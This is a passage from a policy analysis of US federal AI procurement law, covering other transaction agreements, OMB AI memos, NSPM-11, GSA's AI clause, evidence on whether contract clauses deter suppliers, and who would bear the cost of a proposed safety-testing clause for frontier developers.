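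Another section of OpenAI's paperwork is headed "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models". Biddle reports that the disputed text of amendment P00003 describes these as models for national security work that have "minimal refusal rates". A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI says that it rejected the wording and that the final agreement does not contain it. The February 27 amendment has the same heading, but the government redacted the text below it.

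On either account, the disputed wording shows that a testing duty can have very different purposes. Testers who want a model to refuse less will look for unnecessary refusals, while testers under part (b) would look for dangerous capabilities. A clause that required only "testing and evaluation" could lead to tests for unnecessary refusals but none for dangerous capabilities.

Less is public about the May 2026 agreements for classified networks. The Office of Senator Warren (2026) complained in a July letter to the department that the department had released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails". The letter lists eight companies, adding Oracle to the seven in earlier reports.

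OT law also makes some safety information harder for the public to get. For five years, the department does not have to release proposals, confidential business plans and certain technical information that companies submit while seeking an OT. If a developer described its safety tests in a proposal, a records request might not get the public that description. Part (a) of the sample clause would avoid this problem for the safety framework by requiring the developer to publish it.

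### Duties on the department and duties on the developer

Some safety rules apply to an OT project because they bind the department whether it uses an OT or a FAR contract. The best known is Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, which requires the department to test these systems realistically and, for many of them, to get approval from senior officials before developing and fielding them. A military command also cannot use an OT to avoid the department's rules for managing acquisition programs, which, according to the guide, depend on the type of program, not the type of agreement.

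But the directive binds OpenAI or Google only if their agreements incorporate it. The contract language that OpenAI published cites the directive and calls for "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" before anyone deploys AI in an autonomous or semi-autonomous system, but it doesn't specify who must do the testing. Since the sentence cites the directive, the most natural reading is that the department must.

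If the department skipped the tests, having the directive in the agreement could still let OpenAI argue that the department had broken the agreement as well as its own policy. OpenAI could then try to terminate the agreement. Without that wording, a developer would probably have no way to enforce the directive.

The testing is also narrower than part (b). The department would check whether a weapon or other system worked as intended in realistic conditions. A model could pass those tests and still be able to help a member of the public make a biological weapon, because the tests would not check for that. The tests come before the department deploys the system, but possibly long after the developer has released the model to everyone else.

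In its published safeguards, OpenAI says it can independently verify that the department respects its red lines, partly by running classifiers, which are programs that detect prohibited uses. The sample clause would instead let the government check on the developer, and an OT could include both arrangements.

### Who can challenge an OT

GAO does not hear ordinary bid protests over OTs, but it will consider a timely protest that an agency is using its OT authority improperly, as PubK Group explains. In GAO's *Oracle America, Inc* (2018), the Army argued that Oracle had no right to bring such a protest over REAN Cloud's production agreement, but GAO heard the case and recommended that the Army terminate the agreement. In *Understanding Why GAO Sustained Protest of OT Production Contract*, Crusius and Black (2018) note that the Army had given REAN the production work without competition, so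 the award depended on meeting the statute's conditions.

Judges of the US Court of Federal Claims disagree about when an OT is connected closely enough to a procurement for them to hear a protest. In 2019, SpaceX challenged three OTs that the Air Force had awarded its rivals to develop launch systems. SpaceX conceded that the OTs were not procurement contracts but argued that they were connected to the launch contracts the Air Force planned to award later. According to Jones Day's *Court of Federal Claims Finds No Jurisdiction Over SpaceX's OTA Protest* (2019), the court decided it had no jurisdiction and sent the case to a federal district court in California, as SpaceX had requested.

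Later judges found grounds to hear OT cases. In a case about a follow-on production agreement with the Army, the court held that the government was conducting a procurement because it was buying goods, whatever authority it used. PubKGroup reports that the court distinguished the production agreement from a prototype agreement, under which it thought the government acquired nothing.

That distinction does not fit frontier AI very well. A company can build a prototype vehicle and keep it, but a department with a prototype agreement for an AI model may use the model every day. A judge could reasonably say the department is already acquiring a service, even if it has not declared the prototype a success.

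Judge Armando Bonilla of the U.S. Court of Federal Claims went further in a February 2025 opinion on a missile defense OT. He called the court "the de facto forum" for protests over the Defense Department's research, prototype and production OTs, with possible exceptions. Arnold & Porter's *Court of Federal Claims Announces Itself as the “De Facto Forum”* (2025) explains that Bonilla wanted a predictable rule after years of rulings that depended on the facts of each case. Raytheon, which had brought the protest, won on jurisdiction but lost the case that June. Northrop Grumman kept the $650 million agreement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Northrop Grumman, US Defeat Raytheon’s Missile System Protest* (2025).

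Less than four months after Bonilla's ruling, another judge took a narrower approach in *Telesto*, the case over an Army business system. Prairie and Clark (2025) report in *Measuring The Scope Of COFC's Telesto Bid Protest Ruling* that jurisdiction depended on when the agency committed itself to a procurement. One trial judge's decision does not bind the others, so the result may depend on which judge gets the case until the Federal Circuit settles the question.

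Even a judge willing to hear a protest would have little law to apply to the sample clause. A developer could not rely on *CGI Federal* to have it removed, because the rule on customary commercial practice does not cover OTs. No statute requires the clause, so a rival could not insist that the department include it. The rival might have a stronger case if the department had announced the clause to all bidders and then dropped it for the winner.

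The department could give rivals a stronger argument by making access for testers a condition of completing the prototype. If it then awarded a large production OT to a developer that had refused access, a rival could argue, as Oracle did, that the prototype was unfinished. The department has broad discretion to decide what counts as success, but it would have to explain why it had ignored its own written criteria.

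## Which AI purchases do the White House memos leave out?

OMB, the White House budget office, sends memos to the heads of federal agencies on how to buy and use AI. Agencies have to follow these memos, but a vendor takes on a duty only when an agency puts it into a contract. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025) calls such memos "intermediate instruments" because they turn broad principles into procedures.

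Three memos are in force. M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), covers how agencies use AI. It requires extra precautions for "high-impact" uses, such as deciding who gets a government benefit. M-25-22, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), came out the same day in April and covers how agencies buy AI. M-26-04, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), followed in December. It carries out Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which President Trump signed in July 2025.

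OMB does not appear to have amended or replaced any of the three memos in 2026. The Department of Transportation (2026) still repeated M-25-21's limits in its AI policy in July, and the Defense Department issued guidance under M-26-04 in October.

### What agencies must ask vendors for

Under M-25-22, contracts for AI must cover privacy, intellectual property, the use of government data and protection against dependence on one vendor. They must also let the agency evaluate the system regularly. The vendor must either provide "the access and time necessary" for independent tests or run the tests itself while the agency monitors them closely. This resembles part (b) of the sample clause, but the agency tests a product it is buying, for its own purposes, and gets no right to examine the developer's next model.

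M-26-04 applies to LLMs and sets two principles. Models must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and they must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Agencies have to ask each vendor for its acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, guidance for users, and a way to report outputs that break the principles. For some uses, an agency may also ask about training, safety filters and the results of bias tests.

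A model card often describes a model's risks and what the developer did about them, so an agency could learn something about dangerous capabilities from one. But M-26-04 doesn't require the developer to test for those capabilities, and the reporting channel covers biased or untruthful answers, not the incidents in part (c).

OMB recognizes that agencies often buy from resellers and integrators, and says the information available in those cases depends on "the willingness of the actual AI developer to collaborate". An agency buying Claude from a reseller might therefore get only what Anthropic already publishes.

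### How the exclusions differ

The two purchasing memos have different exclusions, so an agency can be free of one and still have to follow the other.

| Purchase | M-25-22 | M-26-04 |
|---|---|---|
| AI for a national security system | Excluded if "acquired for use as a component" | Excluded, but OMB encourages agencies to apply it where practicable |
| Other AI for an intelligence agency | Excluded | Covered if it is an LLM |
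| AI inside ordinary commercial software | Excluded if the software is a "common commercial product" | Covered if it is an LLM |
| AI that a contractor uses "incidentally" | Excluded | Excluded |
| LLM under a free, open-source license | No special exclusion | No contract terms required, but agencies should check the model |
| Contract older than the memo | Covered once the agency exercises an option to extend it | Agencies should add the terms by the next extension option, where practicable |

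The exclusion for national security systems depends on the system, not on which department owns it. Under 44 U.S.C. 3552(b)(6), the term covers systems that involve intelligence activities, military command or weapons, and systems that must follow the procedures for classified information. It also covers systems critical to a military or intelligence mission, unless they are for routine administration such as payroll. The Defense Department therefore has to follow the memos when it buys a chatbot for routine accounting.

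M-25-22 excludes AI that an agency acquires for a national security system, while M-25-21 excludes AI "when it is being used" in one. If an agency bought a model for office work and later connected it to a classified system, the contract terms would still apply, but M-25-21's precautions would not cover the classified use.

M-25-22 excludes every element of the intelligence community, whatever it is buying. M-26-04 has no such exclusion, so an intelligence agency buying a chatbot for recruitment paperwork would apparently have to ask for neutrality terms but not for the testing rights in M-25-22.

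M-25-22 covers contracts from solicitations issued on or after September 30, 2025, and older contracts when an agency uses an option to extend them. If the agency and vendor instead extended an older contract by negotiating an amendment, the agency could argue that it had not used an option and that the memo therefore did not apply. M-26-04 says agencies "should" change existing contracts "to the extent practicable", which is weaker than a requirement. Hickok (2026) criticized M-26-04 for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts and for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

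### Four purchases under the memos

M-25-22 exempts a product if it is widely available to the public and has "substantial non-AI purposes or functionalities". OMB's example is a word processor that suggests text and corrects grammar. An office suite that includes a writing assistant would probably be exempt, but an assistant sold as a separate subscription would probably not be, because its main purpose is AI. A government edition of the suite might lose the exemption, since OMB distinguishes widely available products from those "specialized or customized for agency use". That edition could still be a commercial product under FAR Part 12, which allows many modifications.

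M-26-04 has no exemption for the suite, and agencies "must also request information" about LLMs inside other software they buy. But an agency may read an exemption into the memo. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers, applies the neutrality rules only where AI is a "predominant function" of the purchase, and names Microsoft Office as an example of a product that may be exempt. (GSA's AI clause has a narrower exemption for incidental features.) M-26-04 doesn't contain the Energy Department's limit, so two agencies could buy the same suite on different terms.

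Both memos apply in the simplest case, a chatbot license for a civilian agency, because AI is the whole product. If the agency orders the license under an old GSA Schedule contract, there is a small question about whether M-25-22 applies. The Federal Circuit's reasoning in *CGI Federal* suggests that the agency's request for quotes would count as a new solicitation. The question doesn't arise under M-26-04, which covers each "solicitation or order".

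A coding agent on a classified network falls outside both memos because the network is a national security system. The same agent would be covered if the Defense Department bought it to maintain payroll software. Other rules may still apply to people using the agent on the classified network. Harper's *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's chief information officer approved the procedures, which took effect on September 8. ISOO's *Responsible Use of CNSI and CUI with AI* (2026), a notice from the office that oversees the government's classification system, gives agencies guidance on using AI with classified information. Neither replaces a contract term that requires the developer to test its model or report incidents.

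A model inside an intelligence platform is further from the memos' reach, because the platform is a national security system, the buyer may be an intelligence agency, and an integrator probably supplies the model. The developer could not use the exclusion for "incidental" AI, since the platform depends on the model, but it would not need to while national security systems are excluded. Even if OMB removed the national security exclusion, an agency would still need the integrator to pass the terms on to the developer.

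These exclusions leave out some of the models that the sample clause is most concerned with, such as versions retrained to refuse less often in classified work. An agency could still ask for M-25-22's testing terms when buying a classified system, but the memo would not require it to.

### What governs national security systems now

The Biden administration had a separate policy for these systems. President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 in October 2024, and the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) accompanied it. Together, the framework and OMB's general memo of the time were meant to cover all federal AI use.

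That memorandum is no longer in force. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, 2026, "rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance". That guidance presumably includes the framework.

NSPM-11 ordered a new policy for AI in national security systems within 90 days, by September 3. OMB was to write it with the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) re-established in the same month as NSPM-11. The policy was to be as consistent with M-25-21 as appropriate. It does not appear to be public, though officials could have issued it without releasing it. NSPM-11 also called for a classified annex.

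In the meantime, M-25-21 refers agencies to older guidelines: the Defense Department's responsible AI strategy, the intelligence community's principles of AI ethics and the directive on autonomous weapons. NSPM-11 ordered an update of the directive and matching revisions to agencies' other policies. Guidelines like these also depend on staff following them. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by Congress's watchdog in which officials said that AI projects did not always closely follow the department's guidelines.

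NSPM-11 affects contracts mainly by limiting what vendors can do. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable an AI system their personnel depend on, or materially change one without the government's knowledge and approval. The heads of national security agencies are to end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency can grant exceptions for up to a year at a time. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) predicts that agencies will turn the memorandum's main policies into contract requirements.

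This could conflict with part (a) of the sample clause. A developer might commit in its safety framework to restrict or withdraw a model if it discovers a dangerous capability. Part (a) would require the developer to keep that commitment, but a contract written under NSPM-11 might forbid it from doing so without permission. OpenAI's power to update its safeguards in the cloud could raise the same problem. A drafter could reduce the conflict by requiring the developer to notify the government first and letting officials decide whether to keep using the model on national security systems.

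Parts of the memorandum would support safety testing. It asks the Defense Department and intelligence officials for standard methods of testing AI, and for partnerships in which agencies and companies could run joint red-team exercises (simulated attacks to find weaknesses). But the partnerships are only for "willing" companies and aim to protect AI from theft and attack. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argued in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 pays only lip service to constitutional rights and privacy. The memorandum makes commanders and agency heads accountable for obeying the law, but it creates no rights that anyone outside the government can enforce.

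Congress could fill part of the gap. A bipartisan Senate bill would direct the defense secretary to create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The reporting requirements could partly substitute for part (c), depending on which incidents they covered.

### The Pentagon's October memo

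The Defense Department issued its contract language for the neutrality principles on October 20, 2026, more than seven months after OMB's deadline for agencies to update their procurement policies. John Tenaglia, who runs the department's contracting policy office, wrote in the memo that complying with the White House's directives was mandatory.

*Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes three templates. The first helps the office requesting the AI choose what information to ask for, the second tells bidders which documents to submit, and the third provides contract language for a statement of work. Contracting staff can adapt all three to the purchase and its risks. The Pentagon memo went to the military departments, three commands (Special Operations, Cyber and Transportation), and the defense agencies and field activities.

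Harper's account mentions neither national security systems nor OTs. Since OMB's memo excludes national security systems, the mandatory part probably does too, although officials could voluntarily use the templates for those systems. OTs are harder to classify because M-26-04 covers "any LLM procured by an agency", and a developer could argue that an OT is not a procurement. The department could answer that it is obtaining a model either way. Without an express instruction like the department's 2020 memo on Section 889, an agreements officer could reasonably treat the new language as optional.

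In a commercial contract, the vendor's license might also take precedence over neutrality language in a statement of work, unless the contracting officer stated otherwise.

### A precedent for conditions on model behavior

The neutrality order shows that a president can use commercial contracts to set conditions on how AI models behave, without a new statute. FAR Part 12 allows such terms because they implement an executive order. The order also covers some training decisions, since developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless a user asks for them or can readily see them.

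Contracting officers must put the Energy Department's clause in contracts for information technology services involving AI, among others. It flows down to "all subcontractors at all tiers", which is broader than GSA's clause, which covers suppliers that handle government data. A safety clause with the Energy Department's flowdown would be more likely to reach a developer that supplies its model through an integrator. But the department left out the contracts under which companies and universities run its national laboratories, saying that research there raised complications it would address later.

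OMB also told agencies to label the neutrality terms as material to eligibility and payment, so they can end a contract if a vendor refuses to fix a violation. The label could also help the government in a False Claims Act case, where it must show that a false statement was material. The label would not be enough by itself, because the Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that calling a requirement a condition of payment does not automatically make it material.

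A president could reuse most of this process for catastrophic risk. An order could require LLM developers to publish and follow a safety framework, OMB could list the documents to request, and agencies could write the clauses. OMB issued its memo about five months after the neutrality order, and the Pentagon issued its templates nearly fifteen months after the order, so a safety order might take a similar time to reach defense contracts.

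The comparison is weaker on substance. Neutrality terms are more closely connected to the purchase than parts (a) and (b) of the sample clause, because a biased answer can affect the agency that paid for the model. Vendors can also meet many of the neutrality requirements with documents they already have, while giving government testers early access would require more of them.

M-26-04 also expires on December 11, 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise. Clauses already in contracts would remain until the parties changed them or the contracts ended, but OMB would no longer be instructing agencies to put them in new contracts.

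## Do government-specific clauses drive technology suppliers away?

Congress created Part 12's exemptions and the OT authority partly because it believed that special government terms keep commercial companies out of the federal market. If so, the sample clause could cause agencies to lose access to the models it is meant to make safer. Companies' complaints about government terms are easy to find, but there is much less evidence that a particular clause made a company leave, and hardly any of it concerns frontier developers.

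### What companies say in interviews

GAO's *Military Acquisitions* (2017) draws on interviews with 12 innovative companies that did not usually work with the Defense Department. The companies described six deterrents: the department's complex process, worries about intellectual property, unstable budgets, government-specific contract terms, long timelines and inexperienced contracting staff.

Only one of the six problems is directly about clauses, though clauses also determine who gets the intellectual property. The companies said the problems together made them avoid defense work or put their resources into commercial business. The interviews therefore can't show how many of the 12 would have bid if the terms alone had been different.

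One company compared what it took to prepare two proposals for similar products. The defense proposal took 25 full-time employees, 12 months and millions of dollars. The commercial one took three part-time employees, two months and thousands of dollars. This comparison comes from a single company and concerns the cost of bidding, most of which would presumably remain if the department dropped one clause from the eventual contract.

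Three years earlier, Cox, Moore and Grammich (2014) had interviewed companies and defense staff for *Identifying and Eliminating Barriers Faced by Nontraditional Department of Defense Suppliers*, a report by the research organization RAND. Some suppliers said they were less willing to bid because of the department's poor communication, its complicated selection process, and the extra work involved. ClearanceJobs, a site for people with security clearances, called GAO's list of barriers almost identical to RAND's and criticized GAO for again relying on interviews with businesses that had had difficulties. It also objected to GAO's choice to interview some Fortune 500 companies, arguing that the best innovation may not come from industrial giants.

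The two studies agree, so the complaints are probably real. But a company that has stayed away from government contracts has little reason to tell an interviewer that its product was a poor fit, and a study of such companies leaves out those that disliked the same terms but signed anyway.

### A survey of companies that left

For *The “Shrinking” Defense Industrial Base* (2024), Hyatt and Everhart emailed about 45,000 companies in 2023 that had held defense contracts but seemed to have stopped. Of these, 679 confirmed that they had stopped and gave a main reason. The most common reason, which 165 companies (24%) gave, was that something unfavorable about working with the Defense Department had led them to stop bidding. Another 127 were still bidding but had not won anything recently, and 78 had only ever expected to make a single sale.

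The researchers then looked at what had put companies off. They had answers from 179 companies, including 14 that were still bidding, and each company could name several problems.

| Complaint | Companies naming it | Share of the 179 |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucracy | 81 | 45% |
| Cumbersome solicitation process | 74 | 41% |
| Small-business issues | 34 | 19% |
| Unprofitable or not worth it | 28 | 16% |
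| Cost and pricing rules | 23 | 13% |
| Accounting requirements | 22 | 12% |
| DFARS rules | 19 | 11% |
| Cybersecurity requirements | 18 | 10% |
| Payment problems | 8 | 4% |
| Intellectual property | 1 | 1% |

Contract rules matter to some of these companies, but far more of them complained about the process of getting a contract. Two of the main complaints about rules, on accounting and on cost and pricing, concern requirements that already mostly don't apply to commercial purchases. But "bureaucracy" is a vague answer that could include paperwork that clauses create, so the table may understate the effect of clauses.

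Intellectual property was a major concern in GAO's interviews, but only one company in this survey named it. The most likely explanation is that the two studies reached different kinds of companies. Three-quarters of the survey's respondents had under $5 million in annual revenue and fewer than 50 employees. A software company that never bid because it feared losing its source code would not be in the survey.

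Only about 1% of the emails produced a response. Hyatt and Everhart give a margin of error of five percentage points, which is meaningful only if the companies that answered resemble those that didn't. The survey also came more than two years before the department began phasing its cybersecurity certification (CMMC) into contracts, so more companies might complain about cybersecurity today.

The survey's most useful finding for the sample clause may be that many of the 59 companies that had become subcontractors only did so to escape the burdens of being the main contractor. One said that "the weight of the paperwork often outweighed the equipment being sold." These companies avoided the government's terms but still earned money from its contracts. Frontier developers that sell through resellers and integrators are in a similar position, so a clause without a flowdown might encourage more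 developers to sell that way.

### Clause counts and supplier numbers

The Section 809 Panel, an advisory group that Congress set up to streamline defense buying, reported in 2018 that the number of FAR and DFARS clauses applicable to commercial purchases had roughly tripled since 1995. The Coalition for Government Procurement counted FAR clauses alone and found a similar rise.

These counts are good evidence that the government did not keep its side of the 1994 bargain, but poor evidence that clauses deter suppliers, because they measure what the government asks for and not how companies respond. They also give a clause about texting while driving the same weight as one that requires an outside security assessment. The deterrence theory also fits poorly with the fact that GSA added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to its Schedule when the number of clauses was near its peak, nine days before the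 FAR Council published the shorter Part 12.

The fall in the number of defense suppliers looks like stronger evidence. *Is the Military Attracting New Companies?* (Bresler, Bresler and Lipa, 2026) counts vendors in each fiscal year from 2015 to 2024. The last column below is calculated from its figures.

| Fiscal year | Vendors | New that year | Departing | Departing as a share of vendors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
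| 2015 | 67,797 | 7,886 | 11,818 | 17% |
| 2018 | 60,419 | 6,367 | 10,835 | 18% |
| 2020 | 53,965 | 5,698 | 9,432 | 17% |
| 2022 | 48,700 | 4,094 | 8,682 | 18% |
| 2024 | 48,035 | 5,080 | Not yet known | Not yet known |

The number of vendors fell by 29% while defense spending grew by 68%. Bresler and colleagues blame the rising cost of working with the department, which large companies can absorb and small ones can't. Their slides don't test this explanation, and their figures only partly fit it. If new clauses were steadily driving suppliers out, the share leaving each year should have risen, but it stayed between 17% and 19% through 2022. It was 23% in 2023, though companies that skipped only one year may have inflated that figure. The number of newcomers changed much more, falling by almost half before recovering slightly. Clauses could have discouraged newcomers, but many other factors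 could also explain the drop.

The decline may instead have happened because the department has been putting more of its work into large standing contracts that small companies can't win. A company in Hyatt and Everhart's survey gave this as its reason for becoming a subcontractor. Mergers explain only part of the decline. Some studies have found a similar decline among federal contractors generally, which would make defense-specific rules a less likely cause.

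The data also overstate departures. Hyatt and Everhart found that Lockheed Martin, the largest US defense contractor, had 44 identifiers among the suppliers that had apparently left and 49 among those that remained. After also allowing for single sales and for companies that had become subcontractors or were still bidding, they estimated that the count of departures was too high by about half (plausible range 34% to 64%).

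The slides also show that OTs accounted for no more than 1.8% of new vendors' entries into the defense market in any year. OTs escape nearly all FAR clauses and account for billions of dollars a year, so one might have expected them to bring in many more newcomers if clauses were the main barrier. But the figure doesn't measure each company's importance, and an OT that attracted one frontier developer could matter more than a hundred ordinary contracts with new suppliers of spare parts. The figure might also miss companies that joined through a consortium, because the consortium's manager often receives the award.

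### What the best causal study tests

None of the evidence so far compares similar companies under different rules. *Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) comes closer. It studies an Air Force research program for small businesses that ran two kinds of competition at the same time. The Air Force specified what it wanted in conventional competitions and let companies suggest their own ideas in open ones. The main sample had about 7,300 proposals from 3,200 companies between 2017 and 2019.

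The researchers compared applicants that narrowly won an award with ones that narrowly lost, since these companies should otherwise be much alike. Winning an open award increased a company's commercial innovation and made the military more likely to adopt its technology. Winning a conventional award had no positive effect on new technology but made companies more likely to win more awards from the same program.

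Applicants to the open competitions were also about half as old and half as large as applicants to the others, and were less likely to have won an award from the program before. This supports part of the deterrence argument, because it suggests that how the government buys affects who wants to sell to it. But Howell and colleagues also found evidence that openness mattered apart from its effect on who applied.

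The study doesn't test the effect of contract clauses. The two kinds of competition differed in who decided what to build, and an agency could put the sample clause in every contract awarded through an open competition. The companies studied were also small businesses seeking research money, while frontier developers are very large companies selling a finished product.

No published study appears to compare otherwise similar technology purchases with and without a particular clause. GSA's AI clause may make such a study possible, because it applies to new contracts first and to older ones at different times. A researcher could check whether suppliers stop taking orders, raise their prices or move to other agencies' contracts once the clause applies to them. The comparison would be imperfect because contracting officers have some choice over which existing contracts get the clause.

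### What AI suppliers said about GSA's clause

The companies that commented on GSA's drafts mostly predicted worse terms, higher prices or fewer bidders. Few of the public statements were promises to leave. In March 2026, the law firm Baker Botts warned that the first draft might make GSA contracts uneconomic for AI companies that get only a small part of their revenue from the government. It argued that agencies would have to buy from smaller and less capable providers if the leading ones left. The trade group NetChoice (2026) urged GSA in April to narrow its license and protect developers' innovations so that the government could continue to get "world-class AI".

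The June draft drew more specific complaints. Palantir said it would "significantly undermine the value of GSA contract vehicles", a prediction about GSA's contracts rather than the whole federal market. Will reported that Microsoft shared Palantir's and Nvidia's concern about how the rule would treat open models and models from other companies. Nvidia also pointed GSA to a July letter in which more than 230 companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, called for the protection of open-weight models and argued that relying only on closed models was not inherently safe and could lock users in to one provider. The letter shows broad support for open models, but the companies did not threaten in it to stop selling to agencies.

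Small and medium-sized software companies had different worries. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents them, objected that the government could test a model for bias without revealing its methods until it was already moving to terminate the contract. It said companies would raise their prices to cover the risk of termination, and small ones without large legal departments would be less willing to take part. The association also warned that ChatGPT might be exempt from the June draft as a "common commercial product", while a small company's specialized medical or financial model would have to comply.

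In its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement predicted a "chilling effect", but mainly on contractors' own use of AI. It feared that contracting officers would add the clause, as a precaution, to work in which staff only used a chatbot to draft or summarize documents. PSC thought the compliance burden could fall disproportionately on small businesses.

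All of these groups were trying to change the draft, so they had good reason to emphasize the harm it might do. Their comments are closer to opening positions in a negotiation than to forecasts. Their predictions may still be right, and some comments described practical problems that GSA had to solve.

Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, reported that GSA's final text included changes some industry groups had requested. One of them addresses much of the Coalition's fear. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause by its own terms does not apply when an LLM is used only on a contractor's internal systems.

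### Did anyone leave?

As of early December 2026, no company appears to have publicly withdrawn from GSA's contracts because of the clause. When Will asked for reactions in early October, Microsoft declined to comment, and Palantir and Nvidia did not respond.

Some companies still seem willing to sell to the government. Four days after the clause became mandatory, Konkel (2026) reported in *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business* that (US)AI, a Maryland company separate from GSA's USAi platform, had agreed to offer agencies large discounts on software licenses and pilots until September 2028. Google extended its near-free Gemini offer in November. Neither agreement is strong evidence, because it isn't clear that either contains the clause.

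It is also too early to expect many departures. The clause had been mandatory for less than seven weeks, and many existing contracts may not have included it yet. A company that disliked it could let its contract run out, stop offering new products, or send customers to a cloud provider's contract with another agency, all without announcing it. Because GSA removed the terms that developers hated most, the lack of departures doesn't show that they would have accepted the March draft.

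Anthropic's refusal of the Defense Department's "any lawful use" language is the clearest case of a frontier developer losing federal business over a contract term, and it shows that such a term can drive away a leading supplier. But Anthropic had accepted a good deal of government-specific work before then, and it went to court to reverse its exclusion. It objected to what the term would allow, not to special terms in general. OpenAI accepted similar language, which suggests that companies can differ in which terms they will accept.

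Averages from surveys of small suppliers need careful interpretation here because the frontier model market is much smaller. The defense market has about 48,000 vendors and can lose a few without much trouble. Only a handful of companies sell frontier models, so an agency could lose a large share of its options if one of them refused the sample clause. Competition among these companies discourages refusal, however, because a developer that refuses may lose the business to a rival.

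### What the near-free offers suggest

The developers' early OneGov offers, at a dollar or less, suggest that a modest increase in costs would not drive them away, since they were already serving the government at a loss. They may have wanted federal staff to get used to their products, or hoped that having the government as a customer would reassure banks and hospitals. They may also have wanted influence over how the government regulates AI.

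But the offers could just as easily have been introductory discounts. OpenAI and Anthropic now charge agencies by the token, so they may have been giving up revenue in 2025 to earn more later. If so, they valued federal customers for the money and would compare the cost of a clause with what they expected to earn.

A developer can also offer a discount and still refuse legal risk, because it can estimate the cost of a year of discounted access more easily than the cost of a fraud lawsuit or a dispute over what counts as a "serious safety incident". It also has less to lose by turning down a contract that brings in almost nothing.

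The offers are therefore moderate evidence that developers want federal users badly enough to bear some cost. They are weak evidence of how developers would respond to duties covering all of their models, and all four developers made their first offers before GSA published any AI clause.

### Who would bear the cost of the sample clause

A large developer should be able to comply with part (a) of the sample clause with little extra work, because it could use the safety framework it already publishes under California law. But the clause would give the government a new power to enforce that framework, so a cautious lawyer might make the framework vaguer, which would be worse for safety than the developer refusing to sell.

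Part (c) would also build on reporting that state laws require. If it defined an incident the same way those laws do, developers would not have to run two reporting systems.

Part (b) is more likely to cause a refusal, because a developer would have to trust officials with an unreleased model and the clause doesn't specify how long the testing lasts, who sees the results or what the government may do with them. The small companies' complaint about secret tests of bias would also apply. The developer could still release its model on schedule, since part (b) requires access but not approval. Agreeing on the terms of testing in advance would probably do more to keep developers than weakening the requirement, although testers would need to keep some questions secret so that nobody could train a model to pass.

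Resellers and integrators face the most risk. The Coalition told GSA that a contractor using someone else's model often lacks the technical access and bargaining power to make the developer comply. Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company gets its AI under a standard click-through agreement, yet the March draft would have made it responsible for the AI provider's compliance. Under the sample clause, a company like this could be promising that OpenAI had followed its safety framework without being able to check.

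False promises to the government can be expensive for a reseller because the False Claims Act lets private whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf. Whistleblowers brought 1,297 new cases in fiscal 2025, according to Baker Botts. A reseller would normally be liable only if it knew its claim was false or was reckless about whether it was true, but defending a lawsuit costs money even if the reseller wins. A company that earns a small margin on each subscription might sensibly decide that frontier models aren't worth selling to agencies.

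The clause could avoid most of this by having the developer sign its own promise to the government. The reseller would then only have to obtain that document and pass on any incident within 72 hours of learning about it. GSA's final clause already moves in this direction by accepting subcontractors' attestations. The Coalition had wanted a full safe harbor, under which a contractor would not be liable if a model's provider refused to cooperate. That would be too generous for the sample clause, because a developer could escape the duties by refusing to sign. An agency could instead protect the reseller from liability but decline to buy the model until the developer signed.
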